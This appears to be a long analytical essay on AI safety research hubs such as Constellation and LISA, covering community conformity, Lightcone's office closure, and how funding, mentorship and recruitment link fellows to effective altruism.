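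Buck Shlegeris of Redwood said there was a "maybe 20%" chance of AI misalignment making normal life impossible within a year. His estimate included death, enslavement and collateral damage such as a major war. Earlier that year, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

These estimates cover different events over different periods, so they do not show who is more pessimistic. They also come from senior people speaking for themselves or their groups, and fellows may think differently. Still, a newcomer who thinks such a disaster is almost impossible would disagree with some of the most respected people in the field.

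People who share these fears can disagree sharply about what to do. Omega had heard that some of Redwood's leaders thought other safety groups, including Anthropic, published papers containing false claims. Ben Pace of Lightcone wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seemed from a distance to have "disastrously optimistic views" about how easy alignment would be. A fellow in Berkeley could probably attack Anthropic's strategy over lunch and find allies, but would find fewer if they doubted that AI could cause human extinction at all.

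Wennerberg also objects to how these researchers talk. In Wennerberg's view, Hubinger reported the possibility of extinction in the tone of a fun fact, while Shlegeris hid it among dry qualifications. A fellow might pick up this manner well before changing any beliefs, and learn to answer a question about the end of the world with a percentage. Percentages help two people who say 5 and 40 per cent see how far apart they are and look for the reason, but the habit can sound very odd to outsiders.

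Outside this community, expressing worry about extinction can be awkward, as expressing doubt about the risk might be at a hub. At a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why people worried about extinction had so little to do with those protesting against data centres, and the audience laughed. Wennerberg assumes that the researchers sincerely believe their forecasts.

 

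### What roommates do to each other's politics

People mostly choose who they spend time with, so similar views among colleagues are weak evidence that they have influenced each other. American universities provide a better test when they assign first-year students roommates more or less at random.

Strother (2021), in *College roommates influence each other's political ideology*, summarises a study he carried out with four colleagues. They asked first-year students at two universities to place themselves on a left-right scale before the year began and again near its end. Yirka (2020), in *College roommates found to have influence on first year students' political ideology*, identifies the universities as Michigan and Cornell and the survey dates as August 2009 and April 2010. In all, 1,632 students completed both surveys.

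Only 24 per cent of the students changed how they described themselves, mostly by a small amount. They tended to move slightly towards the politics of a more conservative or more liberal roommate. Over the year the share of liberals fell from 47 to 44 per cent and the share of conservatives rose from 18 to 19 per cent. Yirka reports that the researchers could not trace any change to professors or to the college's political climate.

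The students had not picked their roommates for their politics, so this is good evidence of influence, though the kind of influence is less clear. They answered online and had little reason to please a roommate, so a real change of mind is more likely than a show of agreement. They may have changed their minds because of arguments, or because a view came to seem normal once someone they liked held it.

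The effect is small enough to warrant caution about stories that lunch conversations convert fellows. Most students described their politics the same way after living with another person for about eight months, whereas an Astra fellow stays for only five months and goes home in the evening.

Fellows' views may shift more at a hub, though. A forecast about AI is probably easier to change than a political identity, especially for a newcomer who has never thought about the subject in detail. Roommates who disagree also move each other towards the middle, whereas a fellow surrounded by people who share a view is influenced in one direction and has little effect on them.

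Strother told PsyPost that the study covered only the first year of college and that things might have changed since 2010. Fellows are also mostly older than these students, and they join fellowships to learn from the people around them, so the results can only be a rough guide.

### Omega's findings on Constellation's culture

Omega's 2023 critique of Redwood also covered Constellation's culture. About ten or more people, including five Constellation members, described pressure to conform or defer to others, for instance in lunchtime conversations. They said they could not act as freely there as they wanted.

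Omega explained in the comments that people felt they had to please funders and senior leaders, and tried to fit in by behaving as they thought those people wanted. Omega thought this pressure was stronger at Constellation than at Lightcone or in Open Philanthropy's own offices, though it might exist there too.

Another five to ten people, two or three of them members, felt that others saw them more as potential dates than as colleagues, both inside and outside Constellation. Omega acknowledged that work and private life overlapped so much among effective altruists in the Bay Area that it was sometimes hard to assign an incident to one or the other, and that this was not Redwood's fault. Its sources were also concerned that the people who ran these offices paid little attention to the problem. Others told Omega that they felt uncomfortable visiting because of the work culture and the lack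 of gender and racial diversity.

These numbers are hard to interpret because Omega did not say how many people it had asked, and the two groups may overlap. People with complaints are more likely to talk to a critic than people who are content, but those who depend on a small field for jobs have good reason to say nothing, even anonymously. Five members are enough to show that the problem was not limited to one person, but far too few to show that it was typical.

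Omega also corrected the section several times within days of publishing it. It removed a complaint about unwanted flirting after the person who had reported it clarified that the incident had not happened at Constellation. It also separated events in the office from things members had done elsewhere. The corrections show that Omega was willing to check its claims but had published some of them too early.

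A commenter called Larks argued that the original wording about social pressure was "so broad as to be effectively meaningless". Larks pointed out that every organisation pressures people to behave in certain ways, such as wiping down exercise machines after use, and that employers expect some deference to managers. Omega agreed that the claim was hard to judge and added the detail about lunch. This makes the claim easier to assess, because a colleague at another organisation shouldn't expect deference at lunch. But Omega still gave no example of an opinion that someone had been afraid to express.

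A woman who worked at ARC Evals, a research group that had used the office while it was getting started, had a much better experience. She felt very comfortable at Constellation and had never felt that she needed to defer or that people valued her dating potential over her ideas. She also said she was socially close to Redwood, happy to hold her ground, and sometimes oblivious to things that bothered others. Neel Nanda also said he liked Constellation a lot. Both accounts are compatible with Omega's, since a confident person with friends in the building risks less by disagreeing than a newcomer does.

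The clearest case of deference in Omega's critique comes from a training camp held elsewhere in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–23. A speaker reportedly told participants that only Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center, had a good research agenda. The speaker reportedly added that the best thing they could do was work for Redwood or, if they were clever enough, for Christiano's group, but that they were not clever enough. This reminded Omega of the years around 2015 to 2017, when people recommended MIRI's research largely because they trusted its staff. MIRI had published little that outsiders could assess, and it later said that its research directions had failed.

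### Constellation since the complaints

Bill, who helped run the office, replied to Omega that Constellation cared a lot about being welcoming and comfortable for members and visitors. Constellation separated from Redwood later that year, which removed one source of pressure because members no longer had to share an office with a research group that controlled their desks. The growth in numbers may also have helped, since a fellow who finds one lunch table oppressive can sit at another in a building with more than 200 regular users.

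Constellation does not appear to have published what it changed in response to the complaints, or any figures on how members feel about speaking freely. Fellows' public comments since then are mostly praise that Constellation selected for its own website. Harry Mayne, a spring 2026 fellow, wrote on Constellation's Astra page that working with Owain Evans had taught him "how to conduct great empirical research and communicate it effectively", but his comment doesn't show whether he felt free to disagree.

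Other testimonials are about belonging. Constellation quotes Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, as saying that he had always wanted to join a team of very clever people giving their all to something meaningful, and that Constellation was the only place that had ever felt like that. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project praises the "values-driven individuals" there. Feeling at home can make people bolder, because they trust their colleagues to take criticism well, but it can also make them more cautious, because they have more to lose by falling out with the group.

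### Why Lightcone closed its offices

On 26 January 2023, Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace explained the closure in internal messages that Lightcone later published. Habryka had assumed that the effective altruists, rationalists and alignment researchers around him were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. An office that helped them do more of the same was very valuable if he was right, but it would increase the harm if their work was harmful.

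Habryka had begun to doubt this assumption before FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the collapse made his doubts much stronger. FTX had been a major donor to the movement, and its leaders had committed fraud. He thought the scale of the fraud was somewhat unusual, but he saw its causes elsewhere in the community: a weak commitment to honesty and a readiness to justify aggressive plans by their expected results.

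His other main fear was that people worried about AI had sped up its development. He thought their ideas had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Alignment researchers had also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He suspected that this method had made the models easier to sell and so attracted a great deal of investment. Anthropic's plan seemed to him to depend on trusting its leaders, and he did not think he could judge their character much better than he had judged that of FTX's leaders.

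Some of Habryka's complaints were about what people felt able to say. In a list from October 2022, before the collapse, he said influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten the writers with moderation. Some of the posts argued that OpenAI did not take alignment seriously. Others supported genetically altering mosquitoes to fight malaria, or research to raise human intelligence. None of the people who complained had first argued against the post in a comment. He believed people would have discussed these subjects openly on the site seven years earlier.

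This is stronger evidence that people can suffer for disagreeing than anything Omega reported, because Habryka ran the site and received the requests himself. But it concerns a public website, where an embarrassing post can damage many people's reputations, and conversations in an office may be freer. He also wrote that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment, and that some said they had better ideas after moving away. He did not know whether their work had improved.

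Habryka feared that the inner circles had become more exclusive, and he worried about being left out of some important event himself, even though he was generally well informed. A fellow with a three-month place and no job lined up would have had more reason to worry.

Pace was more concerned with careerism. He thought many newcomers to EA wanted an interesting, well-paid job among "nice nerds" and did not care deeply about working out what was right. Someone he interviewed at the office often could not tell whether a new arrival was curious about a piece of research or was trying to learn how the community handed out rewards, because the questions sounded similar. Another person joined the offices to help find "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano". When Pace asked which qualities of Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, they were looking for, they admitted that they knew little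 about him and were repeating what a colleague often said.

In this case, the newcomer had learned what to say before learning what it meant. Short fellowships may encourage this. Pace thought the SERI MATS fellows had absorbed too little of the culture at his own office, Lightcone, for the effort spent on them, while Omega's sources thought Constellation influenced people too much. Both could be right, because in ten weeks a fellow can easily discover which opinions are welcome but may not have time to learn the reasoning behind them.

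There were also practical reasons for closing. Lightcone was developing the Rose Garden Inn at the same time, and Pace felt he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in an office to understand its culture. He wrote that an office was also a poor place to experiment, because its operator had mostly promised to provide a basic service and then stay out of people's way.

### Objections to the closure

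One commenter asked what difference the closure would make. The commenter believed that the organisations in the building had raised money for a new office within a few weeks, from the same pool of funders that supported Lightcone. The opening of FAR Labs that March fits this account. If the closure was meant to slow down a community that might be doing harm, it probably achieved little, since much the same people kept working in Berkeley with much the same funding.

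The closure makes more sense as a decision about Lightcone's own time. Habryka had said he could no longer justify putting so much effort into helping the community grow indiscriminately, and that he and his colleagues needed space to reconsider their relationship with it. They could do that even if somebody else opened an office.

Another reader later asked why Lightcone was putting so much into Lighthaven, its events venue, in early 2025 if the offices might have been harmful two years before. Lightcone replied that it had never decided physical spaces were unimportant, but had come to regret investing in the community it first chose. It said Lighthaven was more selective and its large events brought in people from neighbouring communities. A third commenter thought the old offices had been "more 'EA' in a way that seemed bad".

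Lightcone's answer is consistent, but it relies on Lightcone's own judgement of whom to support. A more selective host can keep out careerists, but it can also end up surrounded by people who share its opinions, and the host may find it difficult to tell the two outcomes apart.

### LISA's safeguards against groupthink

LISA's founders treated groupthink as a risk from the start. Fox and colleagues hoped that supporting many lines of research would keep them from all failing for the same reason. They wanted the office to be a "melting pot" of researchers who thought in different ways. They expected some of the ideas to fail, and took this as a sign that LISA was supporting a wide enough range.

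That last point is the most useful because LISA could check it by listing the lines of research its members had pursued, noting which had been abandoned, and seeing whether the list was getting longer or shorter. If every project at a hub succeeded, the hub might be choosing safe ones.

However, researchers who work on different topics may still hold the same beliefs. One may study the inner workings of AI models while another tests them for deception, and both may expect the same catastrophe in the same year. LISA's plan to look for humility and curiosity in applicants addresses this problem more directly, but these qualities are hard to judge from a CV and a reference. Advisory board members might also recognise them more easily in people who share their assumptions.

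Another of the founders' plans could reduce variety. LISA planned to gather opinions regularly on which areas of safety research were having the most impact, and adjust its support to match. This is a reasonable way to spend limited money, but if most of the people it consulted favoured the same approaches, others would gradually lose support, including any that were underrated.

Researchers on LISA's planned fellowship were to meet its research director every two weeks for constructive criticism. Regular criticism can expose a weak argument early, but a fellow may hesitate to argue with someone who helps decide whether their funding continues. Disagreeing with a critic from another organisation in the building would be less risky.

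LISA does not appear to have published results from the regular reviews of residents' work that its founders planned, or evidence on whether its members' views have become more alike. Its best protection against this may be that ARENA, LASR and Pivotal each choose their own participants, so no single group decides who works in the office. The founders did not list this as a safeguard.

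## Whether the hubs tie new cohorts to effective altruism

Constellation and LISA link many fellows to EA through funding, and Constellation also gives some of its fellows mentors who work for Coefficient Giving. There is much less evidence that fellows adopt the movement's beliefs. Nobody appears to have published a survey asking fellows at either hub whether they consider themselves effective altruists.

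### Four different ties

People who say that the hubs tie newcomers to EA could mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Kind of tie | What would show that a fellow has it | What would show that the hub caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Records that trace the fellow's stipend, desk or later grants to EA donors | The fellow would not otherwise have taken money from those donors |
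| Personal contacts | Mentors, colleagues or friends who belong to the movement | The fellow first met them at the hub or through it |
| Shared beliefs | Agreement with ideas that are more common in EA than among other people who worry about AI | The fellow's answers change more than those of similar people who did not come |
| Calling oneself an effective altruist | A "yes" to a direct question | A "no" on arrival and a "yes" afterwards |

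Suppose a lawyer leaves a job in national security for Astra's strategy stream. Part of her stipend comes from Coefficient Giving, and one of its grantmakers supervises her research on how countries could verify an AI treaty. After five months she joins a think tank. She has ties to EA through her funding and contacts, but she may think it is misguided or may never have given it much thought.

An engineer, by contrast, might have called himself an effective altruist since university and give a tenth of his salary to malaria charities. He comes to Constellation on the Anthropic fellowship, with funding and a mentor from Anthropic. He already held the beliefs and used the name before he arrived, so the hub is not responsible for either.

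One tie can lead to another. For example, the lawyer might become friends with her supervisor, attend an EA conference and like the people there. But it would take evidence to show that this happens to fellows, and how often.

### Money

Funding is the best-documented tie to effective altruism (EA), at least for the hubs themselves. Asya Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that tries to bring more capable people into work on global catastrophes. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Bergal writes that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and that its biggest recipients include Constellation, LISA, MATS, BlueDot Impact, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that grew out of EA. The same team therefore funds the hubs and some of EA's central institutions.

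Whether that makes Coefficient Giving an EA donor depends partly on how the term is defined. It pays for much of what holds the movement together, but Bergal's team now works mostly on AI and wants to increase the number of people who can prevent a catastrophe, whether or not they join EA. It seems fair to call its grants EA-linked, but fellows do not endorse EA by accepting a stipend funded by them.

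The records also trace funding only as far as the hub, since neither Constellation nor LISA publishes how much of each fellow's costs each donor covers. If Anthropic and OpenAI pay for their own fellows, as seems likely, Coefficient Giving may be subsidising only those fellows' desks and lunches. At LISA, one would have to trace the donors of each visiting programme separately.

### Who the mentors work for

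In June 2026, Constellation listed 45 mentors for Astra's current cohort.

| Employer | Strategy and governance | Empirical research |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 13 | 0 |
| Safe AI Forum | 5 | 0 |
| AI Futures Project | 4 | 0 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 3 | 0 |
| RAND | 2 | 0 |
| acorn | 2 | 0 |
| Redwood Research | 0 | 5 |
| Truthful AI | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 2 |
| Employers with one mentor each, and one independent mentor | 5 | 2 |
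| Total | 34 | 11 |

Coefficient Giving employed 38 per cent of the strategy mentors, more than twice as many as any other employer, but none of the empirical mentors. The two empirical mentors in the last row came from Anthropic and SecureBio, a biosecurity group. Overall, 29 per cent of Astra's mentors worked for Coefficient Giving, the hub's main funder. Bergal was one of them, so a fellow could be supervised by someone on the team that funds the building.

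The list doesn't show how many fellows each mentor took, and some may have taken none. It gives mentors' employers, which are only a rough guide to personal ties. Bergal asked several people how they came to work on AI risk and published quotations with summaries written by Anthropic's model Claude. Bergal chose the people and warns that they are not representative, but three of the stories involve Astra mentors at Coefficient Giving.

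Catherine Brewer has clear ties to EA. Brewer found 80,000 Hours before university, read *Doing Good Better*, an introduction to EA, and helped run activities for Oxford's EA group. Brewer became interested in AI safety by arguing about it with friends there. Someone from the group then suggested the ERA fellowship, and after another fellowship Brewer got a job at Coefficient Giving.

Rachel Weinberg, who now manages events at Constellation, got into EA at school through friends and particularly credits Nick Gabrieli. Weinberg's staff page biography mentions only AI safety events and a job as an engineer, so a count based on those biographies would miss this tie.

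Max Nadeau's account to Bergal doesn't mention EA. He worried about human-level AI at school, met people at Harvard who worked on AI safety, and went to a small workshop on global catastrophes. That led to a teaching job and then an internship at Redwood, where he got to know a grantmaker who later offered him a job. He may well have had EA friends, but by his account he works for the funder because of AI safety contacts, and one of his fellows could learn a good deal from him without hearing about EA.

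Coefficient Giving's staff may also be mentors simply because they know the subject. A grantmaker reads proposals from all over the field, sees which ideas fail, and can warn a fellow that other groups are already writing the same paper. Someone new to AI strategy needs to know these things. This would explain why the funder's staff are absent from the empirical stream, where fellows need someone who runs experiments every week. Even Nadeau, who makes grants for technical research, mentors in the strategy stream.

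That is a good reason to invite them, but whatever the mentor's motives, the fellow still leaves knowing somebody at a large funder with close links to EA, and that person knows the fellow's work. An unknown but probably substantial number of fellows in the strategy stream make such contacts. The tie is weaker in the empirical stream, where the largest group of mentors comes from Redwood. Coefficient Giving has funded Redwood heavily, but these mentors spend their days on research rather than on grants or community building.

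### Recruitment through EA channels

Constellation advertised for the current Astra cohort at least twice on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. In the longer post, for the strategy stream, Constellation asked for previous engagement with AI safety but did not mention EA. It also said that many of the mentors worked for grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving, presumably to attract applicants.

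A shorter post covered both streams. One reader commented on Constellation's announcement to ask whether anyone had heard back after the coding test. At least one applicant to the empirical stream therefore seems to have used the forum, though one comment is little evidence about the others.

EA's opportunities board also advertised Constellation's Astra fellowship in 2026, and listed "Direct/increased engagement with EA" among the fellowship's "routes to impact", alongside skill-building and networking. Read literally, this is the most direct statement that Astra brings people closer to EA.

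The label is weaker evidence than it looks, because the board's 2025 listing for Constellation's previous round didn't have it. That listing instead mentioned the chance to learn about "important cause areas" and test one's fit for a career. Nothing Constellation has published about Astra suggests that it added EA activities between the two rounds, so it is more likely that somebody filled in the form differently. According to a note, AI generated the text of both listings, but it is unclear whether this includes the labels. Constellation's own descriptions of Astra do not promise engagement with EA.

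Advertising in these places shows where Constellation hopes to find good applicants. It is poor evidence that the hub creates ties to EA, because people who read the EA Forum already have some. If half of a cohort came from the forum, that would be a selection effect, and the hub might not change any of them. Data on where applicants and successful candidates first heard about Astra would answer part of this question, but Constellation does not appear to have published it.

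### Beliefs

Fear of a catastrophe is weak evidence that someone holds EA beliefs, because people can want to prevent human extinction for the sake of their own children. Constellation's stated aim of preventing catastrophes from AI doesn't depend on any particular ethical theory, and neither its mission statement nor LISA's refers to EA.

More distinctive ideas would make a better test, such as willingness to change causes and scope sensitivity, the principle that a harm to a million people should count for far more than a harm to a thousand. A survey could ask fellows whether they would leave AI safety if they learned they could save more lives by preventing pandemics. Many committed effective altruists would feel they ought to say yes, while a researcher who simply finds AI important or fascinating might not.

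Astra's strategy stream leans towards this way of thinking. Constellation preferred applicants with experience in cause prioritisation, and gave grantmaking and "macrostrategy research" as examples. Macrostrategy is research into how civilisation should handle very large changes, and Forethought, a research group co-founded by the EA philosopher Will MacAskill, uses the same word for its work. Constellation named Forethought as one of the stream's mentor organisations, although none of the 34 mentors on the June list gave it as an employer. Someone from an EA student group would recognise the term "cause prioritisation" and know what to write in the application, while an economist at a finance ministry may have compared priorities for years without calling it that.

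The empirical stream's requirements do not show the same preference. But one of its mentors, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, told Bergal that getting people with "scope-sensitive beliefs" to think about advanced AI had worked well. He was speaking about recruitment to the field in general and did not say that he chose fellows on this basis. Still, this is another example of selection, because he was praising the recruitment of people who already thought this way.

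In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 attendees of a meeting of EA decision-makers rated their agreement with several statements about AI safety. They agreed most strongly that AI safety work should "include many more people who are not into effective altruism". They also tended to agree that top universities should have separate EA and AI safety groups, and that most outreach about AI should leave EA out.

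The same people leaned towards making some EA principles, such as scope sensitivity, a core part of the AI safety field, though many neither agreed nor disagreed. A fellow could therefore pick up EA habits of thought on a programme that never mentions the movement, which some EA leaders would welcome. The sample is tiny, and nobody in it was asked about the hubs. Rethink Priorities also notes that the organisers had chosen attendees with a particular focus on EA's branding and funding, so their views may not represent those of other leaders.

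No one is known to have measured these beliefs in an Astra or LISA cohort at the start and end of a programme, or in similar applicants who narrowly missed a place. The wording of Astra's criteria suggests that some strategy fellows arrive with EA-like views, but it is unknown whether they leave with stronger ones.

### Surveys of careers and identity

The closest thing to a field-wide survey of EA ties comes from the funder. In 2023, Bergal's team asked 329 people to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their current career path. The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so, and included staff at AI companies and promising people early in their careers.

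Respondents named university groups most often (82 people, or 25 per cent). Twenty per cent named 80,000 Hours, and 12 per cent named EA Global or the smaller EAGx conferences. Eleven per cent named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who belongs to the rationalist side, and 5 per cent named MacAskill's writing. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding.

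These figures suggest that many people had encountered EA well before they could have worked in a hub. Constellation is not on the list of common answers, which includes influences named by as few as five people. Lightcone had 15 mentions, but 12 were for LessWrong. However, the hubs were new, and the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. A hub might also have mattered to people who had four bigger influences to list.

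Bergal points out that the team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that try to bring people into the field. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have made them think of Coefficient Giving's grantees. The question was about careers, and someone can get useful advice from 80,000 Hours without becoming an effective altruist. The 12 per cent figure counts only respondents who called a conference a top influence, not everyone who had ever attended one.

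The route into the field has probably changed since then. Bergal thinks that many more people doing important AI safety work arrived through EA before 2023, and that people now more commonly discover AI safety directly. The published stories include some examples, such as Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood, who joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety society, met Shlegeris at a retreat, and went on to MATS. EA does not appear in the summary of his career. The evidence is one grantmaker's impression and a few hand-picked cases, but Bergal talks to many people entering the field and has no obvious reason to play down EA's part.

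MATS's alumni survey covered jobs, funding and publications, but the published analysis does not report whether respondents identified with EA. ARENA's published surveys at LISA focus on skills, careers and the course itself.

None of the eight fellows quoted on Constellation's Astra page mentions EA, although Constellation selected these testimonials and they are weaker evidence than a survey. Yong Zheng-Xin, from the spring 2026 cohort, enjoyed being among people "who all care deeply about AI safety". LISA writes of building "a community and a movement" to make advanced AI safer. Fellows may well come to see themselves as members of an AI safety movement that has its own offices, events and heroes.

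Some of the people new fellows join used to call themselves effective altruists. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay reposted on the EA Forum, describes a growing number of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. It compares the trend to a "tidal wave" but gives no count. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, reports the related view that the rise of AI safety has made EA "a legacy movement set to fade away". He disagrees, and wants EA to take on the whole task of making the arrival of very advanced AI go well, including neglected subjects such as the welfare and character of AI systems.

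This makes a yes-or-no question about identity hard to interpret. A 35-year-old mentor who ran an EA group in 2015 and a 23-year-old who has barely heard of EA might both answer "no". A useful survey would also ask whether people had ever used the label or been to an EA conference, and how they first came across AI safety. Asking again six months after the fellowship would help to separate lasting changes from enthusiasm expressed out of politeness to the hosts.

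### Offices founded under the EA name

London had an openly EA office when LISA opened. Arcadia Impact, formerly London EA Hub, ran a coworking space in central London for professionals and students. Over about eight and a half months from May 2023, it recorded 191 different users, including guests, and more than 2,800 visits. The average recorded visit lasted about seven and a half hours, roughly a working day.

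Around January 2024, someone on the EA Forum asked how Arcadia was related to LISA. Arcadia replied that the two had no official connection and had not worked together on any projects. Its events were for students and young professionals who were new to AI safety, while LISA's were for people already doing research. Arcadia's office was also open to people working on other causes, and most of its users came as individuals, whereas LISA housed organisations and training programmes. A few people had signed up to both offices, and Arcadia expected the two to accept some of the same people.

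Arcadia ran a project for students called Safe AI London, a name almost identical to the legal name of LISA's charity. The two were separate, and LISA did not grow out of the London EA Hub, although people could easily assume otherwise from the similar names.

Arcadia also shows that an organisation can drop the EA name and keep its ties to the movement. After the change it still supported EA groups at four London universities by mentoring student organisers, encouraging the groups to work together, and running retreats and other events. LISA's and Constellation's avoidance of the name in their mission statements is therefore weak evidence of distance from the movement. Stronger evidence is that neither hub is known to run a programme like Arcadia's for student groups, since an office that wanted to recruit effective altruists would probably have some activity with that purpose.

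Fox and colleagues, who founded LISA, planned to strengthen partnerships with similar centres. Their British example was Trajan House, an Oxford office that has housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. They listed it alongside Constellation, FAR AI and a Berkeley university research centre, so they evidently thought it did the same kind of job. It is unclear whether any partnership followed. They also posted their appeal on the EA Forum, as a duplicate of their LessWrong post.

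### Berkeley and London compared

Constellation has stronger personal links to effective altruism than LISA, because it recruits many of Astra's mentors from its main funder. Fellows who join ARENA or LASR at LISA meet teachers and supervisors chosen by those programmes. The difference between the cities is not strict, since an Astra fellow who lives in Britain can have a mentor at Coefficient Giving and a desk at LISA.

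LISA has held the more visible EA events. In May 2026 it invited people to a conversation with MacAskill, timed to follow EA Global's London conference, and 127 had registered when LISA's listing was online. It also co-hosted *Reflect & Connect*, a morning event for conference attendees who worked in AI safety, which was full with 55 people registered.

These were two of the five events on LISA's calendar at the time. The proportion would probably be lower in a month without a big EA conference in the city. The registrations don't show how many guests were fellows, or how many had come to EA Global anyway. Everyone at *Reflect & Connect* was supposed to have attended the conference, so the event could strengthen existing ties to effective altruism but was unlikely to create new ones.

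MacAskill's talk is more likely to have brought in newcomers. LISA advertised his recent work on the character of AI models, AI-assisted coups and making deals with AI systems, subjects that might attract a researcher with no interest in EA. A fellow who came for these subjects could have left interested in his other work, but it would take a survey of the audience to know whether any did.

London itself may affect fellows' ties to effective altruism more than LISA's events do. Arcadia called it the largest EA hub in the world, with groups at several universities and many professionals working on different causes. Fellows can meet effective altruists there most weeks without LISA's help, but in a city of nine million people they can also easily avoid them. Avoiding them would take more effort in Berkeley, where EA and the rationalist community overlap heavily with the circles in which AI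 safety researchers live and socialise.

Some of LISA's leaders, like Constellation's, have a background in effective altruism. Ryan Kidd, a trustee, helped run an EA group at the University of Queensland during his physics doctorate, and his concerns shifted from climate change to nuclear winter and then AI. But trustees rarely spend time with visiting cohorts. On the evidence so far, a strategy fellow in Berkeley is more likely to gain a close professional contact from the EA world than a fellow in London, who is more likely to see a poster for an EA-related event.

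### Influence without membership

Those who think the hubs extend EA's influence can argue that this happens even when fellows don't join EA or use its name. For example, a student might read about Astra on the EA Forum, get in partly because of experience with cause prioritisation, study a question that matters to a mentor at Coefficient Giving, and then take a job at an organisation that Coefficient Giving funds. People and money from EA would have shaped the student's work, even if the student sincerely believed that EA had nothing to do with it.

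Each step is possible and some are well documented, but no one has published how many Astra fellows went through all of them. Brewer's career comes close, with an EA group, fellowships at ERA and GovAI (a research centre on AI policy), and a job at the funder, Coefficient Giving. Brewer was never an Astra fellow but now mentors people in the programme.

The counterargument is that such paths are normal in a small field with one very large donor. People who know a lot about AI strategy often work for that donor or for groups it supports, and a programme that excluded them all would have worse mentors. EA's influence may also fade gradually as newcomers arrive from many other backgrounds. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. That is far more than the hubs can seat, and it may count some people twice because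 fellows often do one programme after another, but it is still a very large intake for a young field.

Those who see EA fading and those who see it growing may both be right, if the first are looking at its share of the field and the second are counting its members at conferences. Suppose 1,000 people work in AI safety, 600 of whom came through EA, and another 1,000 join, 200 of whom came through EA. The movement's share of the field falls from 60 to 40 per cent, while the number of people with an EA background rises from 600 to 800.

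The number of newcomers also matters less than who holds the senior roles. Newcomers could make up most of every cohort while people from EA still chose the mentors, wrote the references and approved the grants. Three of the 45 mentors already come from the first Astra cohort, so senior roles can change hands within a few years. If mentors who never had any connection with EA became common, particularly in the strategy stream, that would be better evidence of dilution than a large and varied class of fellows.
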